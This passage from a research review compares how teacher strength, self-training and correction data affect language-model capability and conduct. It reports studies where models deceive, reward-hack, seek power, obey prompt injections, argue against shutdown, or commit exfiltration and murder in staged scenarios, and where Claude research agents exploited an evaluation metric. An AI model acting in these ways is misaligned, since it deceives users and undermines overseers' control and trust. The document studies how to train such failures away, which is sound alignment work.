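Here $y_w$ is the answer the critic preferred, $y_l$ is the one it rejected, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the student after SFT. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the student raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, by more than it raises that of the rejected answer.

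Open models had improved a good deal from this second stage. But the popular SFT datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the critic was often GPT-4. A student that went through both stages had therefore learned from a stronger model than one trained only with SFT.

To separate the two influences, Sharma and colleagues used the same set of about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts throughout and varied the teacher, critic and student models. The teachers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and the critics were GPT-4 and Claude. The students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Some students received only SFT, on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. The others, the RLAIF students, received SFT on a tenth of the prompts and preference training on the rest, using pairs made up of a teacher's answer and the student's own. This split put the RLAIF students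 at little disadvantage, because in a trial with Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on a tenth of them.

The test, AlpacaEval, compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The judge was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, which should have favoured the students trained on the critic's preferences.

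With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, RLAIF beat SFT by more than ten percentage points for most base models. Llama 7B was the exception and gained much less. Sharma and colleagues then trained the students with SFT on GPT-4's answers and no preference training. These students matched or beat the RLAIF students for every base model, and the same was true of SFT on Claude's answers when Claude was the critic. When the critic also supplied the answers for the SFT stage of RLAIF, the preference training added little or nothing.

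A small simulation suggests one reason. It had 100 possible actions, and the teacher's choices ranked around the 80th percentile while the student's ranked around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but only among actions it already tended to try, so plain imitation of the teacher worked better.

The same confusion can arise with correction data. Suppose one student trains on the original answers in a public dataset and another on a frontier model's corrections, and the second does better on a safety test. The corrections may have helped because they repaired the student's particular faults, or simply because a better model wrote them. Training a third student on answers the frontier model writes from scratch to the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

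The study measures how well models follow instructions. The judge had to pick the output that best matched the instruction, and the worked example in its prompt contrasts a correct description of an ophthalmologist with a joke. A student could win such comparisons without becoming any more willing to warn a user or refuse a request. The results are strong evidence that the effect of a different teacher can be mistaken for the benefit of a training method, but they provide little evidence about what causes a change in conduct.

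### Gains from weak supervisors

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that a weak teacher can improve the conduct of stronger students, so the improvement need not come from a teacher's superior ability. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of a dataset of human judgments about which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. OPT-125M then labelled the remaining pairs, and students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels. A separate reward model scored these students about as high as students trained on the human labels, and sometimes higher. When GPT-4 compared the two groups on 100 prompts, the win rate was close to 50 percent for all five students tested.

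Tao and Li also varied the supervisor while keeping the same student, OPT-1.3B. Supervisors with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave nearly equal results. GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human labels, sometimes did worse than the smallest supervisor.

A gain that hardly depends on the supervisor's size is hard to explain as imported capability. But each label carries at most one bit, so the supervisor had almost no opportunity to pass on knowledge. The students also had SFT on the answers the supervisor preferred, which other models had written. And OPT-125M had first learned from human labels, so the preferences it passed on originally came from people. A weak teacher that writes its own corrections has to supply much more than labels.

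Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had studied larger differences in strength. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling:

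$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR above zero means the student outperforms its supervisor, and this gain cannot have come from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain it as elicitation, in which the strong model already understands the task well from pretraining and the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

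PGR was positive almost everywhere but varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, it was often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, is the closest of the three to a judgment about values, and PGR there was only about 10 percent.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap in size was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues reduced this on the language tasks by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. *The Capabilities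 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar limits theoretically. The weak model has to generalise well and be well calibrated, and the strong model must not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

The two studies used different measures, so the 10 percent does not necessarily conflict with Tao and Li's result. Burns and colleagues counted agreement with human labels. Tao and Li scored the students' written answers and found that where OPT-125M disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer in nearly half of the cases. A student can therefore fall well short on agreement with human labels and still write good answers.

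Later work has reached a much higher PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on a chat dataset. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days with methods from earlier research. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about $18,000 of computing. So a very weak teacher can bring out nearly all of a student's ability on one task. However, the agents exploited the metric in ways that Anthropic had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

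### Seven teachers of increasing size

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, come close to the full ablation with written answers. They had seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same prompts, and used the answers to train an 8-billion-parameter student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. SFT raised the student's average on 11 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding, only if the teacher was stronger than the student, and the gain grew with the teacher's strength.

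In a separate experiment, a teacher equal to the student slightly lowered the student's scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own answers, and its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. SFT on a different dataset, with answers from weaker models, brought the average down to 56.1.

Pairs of answers gave a different result. When Geng and colleagues used DPO to make the Tülu student prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter model over answers from the 1.5-billion one, it improved more than it did from SFT on the 72-billion model's answers. They explain this with a simple classifier whose weights are a vector. Suppose $\theta_c$ is the teacher that supplies the preferred labels and $\theta_r$ the one that supplies the rejected labels. The average training step then moves the student in the direction

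$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

If $\theta_c$ is closer to the truth than $\theta_r$, this difference points partly toward the truth, even when both teachers are poor. Their errors add noise, but in high dimensions this noise rarely points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

This matters for correction data because each correction comes with a draft that can serve as the rejected answer. Training on such pairs may raise the student's ability even when the teacher is weak, so an improvement under a weak teacher could still reflect greater ability. A strong teacher may also fail to raise ability. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model left it worse than before, perhaps because training lowered the probability of both answers when both were better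 than the student's own.

Geng and colleagues also ran six safety tests, three on refusing unsafe requests and three on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Ability, average of 11 benchmarks | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
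| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, from much stronger models | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Capability rose in every arm while resistance to jailbreaks fell. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which are the same in all four datasets and may teach the student little about safety. For the largest drop, they point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training the student to prefer Qwen 3B's answers pushes it toward weaker resistance. An evaluator should therefore test the teachers' behavior as well as their capability before ranking them, since the more capable teacher may behave worse.

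Teacher strength can matter a great deal when a task needs skill that the student lacks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training a model to write proofs about Rust programs. With the same pipeline, the model reached 39 percent accuracy when trained on worked examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 percent when trained on examples from the lightweight o4-mini. When the trained models could also debug their proofs, the figures were 49 and 22 percent. Imported capability should produce a gap like this, although the better teacher may partly have elicited skill that the student already had.

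Results are less consistent for general instruction data. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried twenty teachers on five base models and found that larger and stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students. They attributed this to compatibility between teacher and student, which the usual measures of data quality ignore. The seven teachers that Geng and colleagues used all came from one model family, so their styles may have differed less than their strengths.

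### When a stronger teacher lowers ability

Compatibility matters most when the corrections contain reasoning. Training a student on off-model data, meaning answers written by another model, can make it worse at tasks the data doesn't cover. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this in a setting very close to correction training. They had different models rewrite one set of GPT-4.1 answers, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. The rewrites were meant to instil either concern for animal welfare or a tendency to argue against being shut down. The researchers measured ability with GPQA, the set of graduate science questions.

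| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.7–74.2 |
| The student itself | 67.2–68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the student's own family | 67.5–69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4 |

For both traits, training lowered the student's accuracy by several points whichever model did the rewriting, but the loss was about twice as large or more with GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5. Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than the student, yet its rewrites had almost the same effect as the student's own, which suggests that the teacher's strength was not decisive. The drop in accuracy instead tracked how far the rewrites were from the student's own writing, measured by the student's SFT loss on them before training. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that they could not vary this distance separately from the teacher's identity.

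In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld et al. (2026) give a more general reason to consider distance. They found that how much a model forgets in fine-tuning depends on how far its outputs on the new task move from the original model's. SFT can move a model arbitrarily far, while reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to find a nearby solution.

The teacher's strength affected conduct in one case. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced more concern for animal welfare than Qwen3.6-27B's (2.03 versus 1.65 on a 0–5 scale). This is one reason to swap teachers when tracing a single trait.

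In an experiment with a larger student, conduct improved while general ability fell. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus, a far stronger model, reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. They then put the student into staged scenarios that gave it a self-interested reason to commit murder or smuggle something out of a protected system (exfiltration). It did so in roughly 40 to 46 percent of runs before training and 2 to 3 percent afterwards. Its GPQA accuracy fell from about 70 to 48 percent, so greater general ability cannot explain the better conduct. A more serious worry is that a model that reasons less well might also be less able to scheme.

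To test for this, they mixed 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to everyday prompts into the training data. GPQA accuracy recovered to 68.7 percent and misconduct stayed at 4 percent, so most of the improvement in conduct did not depend on the loss of accuracy. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not restore GPQA accuracy, which was 38.9 percent, though this was a single run.

The student had probably not lost its knowledge of science. When it trained on its own generic answers after the Opus data instead of alongside it, accuracy returned to 71 percent, although the misconduct also returned. None of those answers taught science, so they must have brought back an ability that was still there. De la Fuente and Conmy favour an explanation from earlier work on off-model data, which is that imitating another model's reasoning makes the student think in an unfamiliar style that it uses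 badly.

Part of the loss also came from questions the student never finished. When de la Fuente and Conmy updated all the student's weights on the Opus data, it gave a final answer to about 71 percent of the GPQA questions, compared with 98 percent for the untrained model. Letting it write more did not help. Even on the questions it did finish, it scored below the untrained model.

### Measuring ability in every arm

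A stronger teacher may pass skill to the student, as in the Rust study, or leave the student less able than before. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the teacher's benchmark scores, so every arm needs its own ability tests before and after training.

Those tests should include long reasoning. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU showed no clear difference between the student's rewrites and GPT-4.1's, so an evaluator relying on it would have missed the loss on GPQA. Unanswered questions, like refusals, need a separate count.

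Comparing two equally strong teachers can also help separate the effect of strength from the effect of distance. A larger model from the student's own family is strong but close, and a model of the same strength from another developer is usually further away. If only the distant teacher lowers ability, strength is not the cause. The student's average loss on each set of corrections before training is a quick estimate of the distance.

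Training settings can also confound the comparison. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, can greatly reduce the damage from SFT on specialised data. A rate that suits corrections close to the student's own writing may be too high for corrections that differ more from it, so each arm is worth running at two or three rates. If the ranking of the teachers changes with the rate, the experiment has not yet measured the effect of teacher strength.

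Even a careful ablation leaves some doubt if one arm uses a teacher with more knowledge than the student. A stricter design uses no such teacher in any arm.

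## Training with no stronger teacher

In the stricter design, every training answer comes from the student itself or from a simple rule, such as a template that a program fills in. No stronger model wrote these answers, so the student cannot copy a stronger model's knowledge or skill from them. If the student behaves better after training, the improvement did not come from capability imported at that stage.

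Training without a stronger teacher can still raise a model's scores by eliciting ability it already has. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled programming solutions from a model and trained the same model on them with ordinary SFT, without checking whether the solutions worked. Scores on LiveCodeBench rose substantially for six models from three families. The models must already have had the skill, since no teacher supplied it.

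### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

An early large-scale use of a model's own corrections came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an assistant that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. The supervised stage of their method worked as follows:

1. The assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
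2. A prewritten request asks the assistant to identify what is harmful in its answer. It replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second request asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The assistant now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The assistant critiques and revises its new answer in the same way, until there are four revisions. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.
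5. The researchers attach the revisions to the original prompt, leave out the critiques, and fine-tune a model on the result.

They did this for 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts.

The student was a pretrained model, fine-tuned on revisions written by a separate assistant, the teacher. The teacher had already learned to follow instructions and the student had not, so the student's gains in helpfulness and harmlessness could have come from copying the teacher's skill. Comparing the student with the teacher is more useful. Crowd workers judged the student more harmless but less helpful than the teacher, a pattern that copying the teacher's skill would not produce.

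The assistant seems to have needed little help identifying problems. For large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for a critique first, and the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The outside input was direction, given through the principles and a few worked examples of critiques and revisions.

### Ten alignment failures

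*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar restriction to ten kinds of bad behaviour. Research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed the training. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark for each behaviour was kept hidden from them.

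| Failure | What the student does wrong | Student | What is new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in text it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | Tasks that involve using tools |
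| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | Unseen games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
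| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions |

Before each training run, a monitor (also Opus 4.8) read the method's code. It rejected methods that used data from the research agent or any frontier model, had a larger model generate data, or used benchmark data in any form.

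The agents tried to maximise a score called headroom closed. For a benchmark $b$ it is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the untrained student's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. The formula has the same form as the performance gap recovered, with perfection in place of a stronger model's ceiling. Suppose training raises a student from 0.40 to 0.70 on one benchmark, from 0.80 to 0.90 on a second and from 0.50 to 0.54 on a third. It has closed 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 of the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean, $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.08)^{1/3} \approx 0.27$, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.36. If the third benchmark had not moved at all, the overall score would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

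Headroom can reflect missing ability as well as bad conduct, because a perfect score may require knowledge the student lacks. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding benchmarks on which the untrained student scored below 0.05, since such a score may mean that the student lacks the ability altogether.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the headroom, depending on the failure. For deception the figure was 82 percent in the main run. These are the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so luck inflates them somewhat. The held-out results are better evidence. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained student on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original students. In audits with Petri, a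 tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke another into misbehaving, the trained students did better on almost every failure.

Using several benchmarks at once was important. In a separate run, agents that optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on it, but the headroom grew by 11.9 percent on a second benchmark and shrank by 2.0 percent on a third.

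### A loose check on capability

A method also had to pass a capability check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A method failed only if its 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained student's. At these sample sizes, a method could pass despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

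MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores for seven, so a general rise in ability is unlikely to explain most of the gains. IFEval scores, however, fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. A student that has become worse at following instructions could also be less likely to obey an injected command or a jailbreak, and the study does not separate this effect from a real improvement in conduct.

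A model can also look safe by refusing more often. In a week-long run on the larger GLM-4-32B, agents tried to fix ten failures at once, and a separate check rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than before. Of the 73 models that failed some check, 69 failed this one. The highest-scoring of them reached 48.0 on the run's combined measure, compared with 21.6 for the best model that passed every check.

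### Where the training answers came from

Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 74 percent built training data from the student's own outputs. Most also used other sources, with 94 percent using templates or other programmed data and 88 percent using public datasets.

The method that worked best against deception needed little from outside the student model. Gemma-2-2B first answered simple questions, such as ones about capital cities, under neutral conditions. It was then asked the same questions under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a welcome answer, and was trained to repeat its earlier answers. Other examples included a deliberately false statement, and the target response was a fixed opening of three to five words that corrected the statement, followed by the student's own answer. Matching examples included a true statement, so that the student would not learn to contradict everything.

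The facts in these targets came from the student. Training changed only the attention layers, a restriction that blocked nearly all learning of new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' test. The openings came from the research agent. They are too short to carry much knowledge, but they may have affected the student's conduct, as the openings of Llama 2's refusals affected that model's.

Public datasets are a larger gap in the rule. Chen and colleagues give UltraChat as an example of a public dataset, but ChatGPT generated its conversations. The deception method avoided this problem by taking only the questions from its public dataset. Researchers who want to claim "no stronger teacher" should do the same or use only datasets that people wrote.

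How the student trains on its own answers also makes a large difference. For sycophancy, the researchers repeated the search but gave the agents fewer options.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0 |
| SFT on any permitted data, including the student's own answers | 4.5 |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 26.4 |

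Self-distillation again uses a frozen copy of the student. Each row is a single search on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows means little. But the gap between 4.5 and 18.7 percent matters for studies of correction data, most of which use plain SFT. If a student fails to improve on its own corrections, SFT may be the cause.

### Training data for a more capable model

In all these runs, a strong model designed the training for much weaker students. Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, make training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability. The checkpoint had been through some supervised training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training.

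Sonnet 5 could create data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets. The best had around 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65 percent of the headroom on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, reached 72 percent.

Imported capability cannot easily explain the result, because the model used to produce the data was slightly weaker than the student. The result is weaker evidence about how the two kinds of training compare, because Sonnet 5 had optimised against the audit that produced the score, while production training has to deal with much more than ten failures. The checkpoint's earlier training may also have taught it most of the behaviour that the 2,400 examples brought out.

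### On-policy consistency training

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did without fixed training answers. Their student writes a new answer at every step, and a frozen copy of the original student grades it token by token. The two see different prompts. In the sycophancy experiment, the student gets a multiple-choice question with a remark that favours a wrong answer, and the copy gets the same question without the remark. With $\tilde{x}$ for the student's prompt, $x$ for the copy's and $\pi_T$ for the copy, the training signal at token $t$ is

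$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose the remark leads the student to give the wrong option C a probability of 0.6, while the copy gives it 0.05. Then $\delta_t = \ln(0.6/0.05) \approx 2.5$, and training makes C less likely. If both give a token the same probability, the signal is zero.

On-policy training reduced the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, averaged over three models. SFT on answers that the copy had written in advance reduced it to 11.2 percent. Accuracy on questions without the suggestion hardly changed, so the comparison is close to one at equal ability. One question asked what raises the risk of lung cancer and attributed a wrong answer to "a leading expert". Before this training, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the right option, but chose the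 expert's answer. After on-policy training, it chose the right option.

A second experiment is closer to the medical corrections. The copy's prompt includes a safety fact, for example that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student sees only a parent asking for a recipe. Outside knowledge can enter without a stronger teacher, because the facts come from health and safety authorities. To account for this, Han and colleagues tested on safety domains that training had not covered, so the supplied facts were of little use. On these tests, their method beat SFT for two of three models and matched it for the third.

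The method can teach a student only what its copy can be prompted to do, and the researchers say it adds no new knowledge. In the sycophancy experiment, SFT on the copy's answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three ability tests by 15 to 35 points, while the method's on-policy training lowered them by at most about 7.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) compared a similar method with distillation from an external teacher. With the same data, the student that learned from a copy of itself reached a better balance of safety and reasoning.

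### Training on uncorrected answers

A student's behaviour can change even when it trains on its own unedited answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways and then trained them on their own answers. Some of the models showed emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In a control condition, the models trained on their single most likely answer to each prompt. In another, they first reviewed and improved their drafts without being told what to look for.

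| Training answers | Reward hacking (change in points) | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, unedited | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| The model's own, after review | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |

Much of the fall in reward hacking occurred without any correction. A study of correction data therefore needs an arm that trains on the student's unedited drafts. Otherwise, researchers will attribute an effect of self-training to the corrections. When Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the training answers with ones from a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reward hacking fell by less, while answers from the 8-billion-parameter version made it fall by more.

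The rise in sycophancy is consistent with Han and colleagues' result because the students were different. Africa and Mani's students were already sycophantic on ordinary prompts, so their own answers contained the fault. Han and colleagues used ordinary models, which mostly answered well once the user's remark was removed. Self-training needs some prompt under which the student already behaves well.

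### Where the inference can fail

A stronger model may still have influenced the student through the training design. Opus 4.8 chose the questions, templates and training objectives in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, and facts could slip in through a template. An evaluator can check for this by listing all the training text that the student did not write. Filters can also introduce another model's judgment. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own safety answers, but a separate safety model decided which to keep. Like OPT-125M's labels, these decisions carry too little information to teach medicine but can be enough to shift conduct. A stronger AI designer does not seem essential, though. People devised on-policy consistency training, and Anthropic reports that six human researchers, working under the same rules as the agents, developed methods targeting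 deception that closed 20 percent of the headroom on average.

Many students have also learned from a stronger model before the experiment begins. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, the student in the deception runs, by distillation from a larger model. Erichson and Dong saw their largest gain on R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on the answers of its much larger R1. Later self-training may bring out knowledge or habits that these students learned from their teachers. The inference covers only the stage under test, unless the evaluator starts from a pretrained model whose training data are public.

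A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Suppose a student improves when trained on a frontier model's corrections but not when trained on its own. The student may lack the knowledge to correct itself, for example if it has learned that infant fevers are dangerous only above 40 °C. It may also have the knowledge but fail to apply it when revising. Or its revisions may be good but so close to its usual outputs that SFT hardly changes the weights. Grading the corrections before training helps to distinguish these cases. If the student's corrections are as accurate and safe as the frontier model's, missing knowledge is an unlikely reason for the failure.

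Training the student on its own corrections may reproduce only part of the original gain. Suppose training on the frontier model's corrections removes 20 dangerous answers per 100, and training on the student's own corrections removes 12. A gain of 12 is then possible without a stronger teacher. The other 8 could come from facts the student lacked, from a better example of when to warn, or from clearer writing. To find out which, an evaluator has to vary what the corrections contain.

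## Keeping the prompts and changing the corrections

Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (September 2026) is the most detailed ablation so far of what corrections contain. Every arm used the same student, the same training settings and mostly the same data. Epifano changed only a chosen share of the training answers, by deleting them, correcting them, rewording them or swapping them for answers to other questions.

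Epifano deliberately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, which extends well beyond medicine. The corrections therefore had to counteract bad examples in the same training run, whereas in ordinary correction training the student never trains on the faulty drafts.

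Training changed only a rank-1 adapter on one layer, which is a very small addition to the model. In place of a weight matrix $W$ in that layer, the model uses

$$W' = W + s\, b a^{\top}$$

where training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The original weights stay as they were. An adapter this small can shift a model's behaviour, but it has little room for new medical facts.

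Epifano trained each arm with three random seeds and measured two outcomes. The first is the misalignment rate, the share of the student's coherent answers that a judge model scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The student answers the 56 open questions that Africa and Mani used (8 free-form and 48 pre-registered), including one about its views on gender roles. The second outcome is the quality of the student's answers to 200 held-out medical prompts, also scored by a judge model.

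### The arms

In the main experiment, Epifano picked a quarter of the bad rows at random, 1,712 in all, and treated them differently in each arm:

- **Untouched.** The student trains on the full mixture, bad rows included. This is the reference for the other arms.
- **Deleted.** The chosen rows disappear, which tests the effect of having fewer bad examples.
- **Corrected.** A rewriter model replaces each wrong answer with a correct answer to the same prompt.
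- **Paraphrased.** The rewriter changes the wording but keeps every wrong claim. If the rewriter's phrasing were enough to help, this arm would improve too.
- **The dataset's own good answers.** The dataset includes a correct answer to each question, so this arm tests whether the improvement depends on the particular rewriter.
- **New medical prompts.** Correct answers to other medical questions take the place of the chosen rows, which tests whether a correction has to address the prompt that had the bad answer.
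- **Unrelated prompts.** Answers to questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets take the place of the chosen rows, which tests whether medical content matters at all.

The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and Epifano used three versions of the answers. People wrote the first. The rewriter wrote the second under a neutral instruction and the third under an instruction to answer as a careful, honest and harm-avoiding assistant. Another arm added the third version to the full mixture without deleting anything.

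| Treatment of the chosen quarter | Misalignment rate (%) | Medical answer quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 28.5 | 36–40 |
| Deleted | 26.8 | Little measurable change |
| Corrected | 19.5 | 53–55 |
| Deleted, with correct answers to new medical prompts added | 5.1 points above corrected, over six seeds | 6.6 points below corrected |
| Untouched, with safety-instructed answers to unrelated prompts added | 22.7 | 3.3 points above untouched, within the margin for no change |

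GPT-5.6 Luna scored the misalignment rates, and GPT-4o scored the quality ranges in the first and third rows.

Correcting the rows cut the misalignment rate by about a third, while deleting them had little effect. Paraphrasing did not clearly help, so the rewriter's wording alone does not explain the improvement. The dataset's own good answers worked about as well as the rewriter's.

GPT-4.1 judged that 8 of the 1,712 corrections (0.5 percent) failed a strict test for bad advice, while GPT-5.6 Luna judged that 7.9 percent failed the same test. The corrected student remained far worse than the original Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time and scored 93.2 for medical quality.

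### Why deletion does so little

A small number of bad examples can misalign a model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using 12 seeds for each filtering experiment. About 45 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate, and training on a random 5 percent produced a slightly higher rate than training on all of them.

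The choice of examples made some difference. The rate fell to about 40 percent when Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the examples they estimated to be most influential, and rose to almost 55 percent when they removed the least influential fifth.

Deleting bad examples works when nearly all of them are removed. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and training on the mixture gave a misalignment rate of 18.7 percent. Removing half the mixture at random lowered the rate to 13.9 percent. Removing the examples flagged by a judge model, which found 97 percent of the bad ones, lowered it to zero. Other behaviours persist even after researchers remove a lot of data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), removing the 60,000 preference pairs most closely linked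 to sycophancy did not reduce it, although the same technique had earlier reduced a different behaviour by 63 percent.

Epifano's comparison also put deletion at a slight disadvantage. Every student trained for 857 steps, at what appears to be 16 rows per step, or about 13,700 rows. With a quarter of the bad rows deleted, the student would have repeated some of the remaining rows to fill those steps. It would have seen bad rows about 5,900 times, compared with 6,850 in the untouched arm and 5,140 in the corrected arm. Part of correction's advantage could therefore come from diluting the bad rows.

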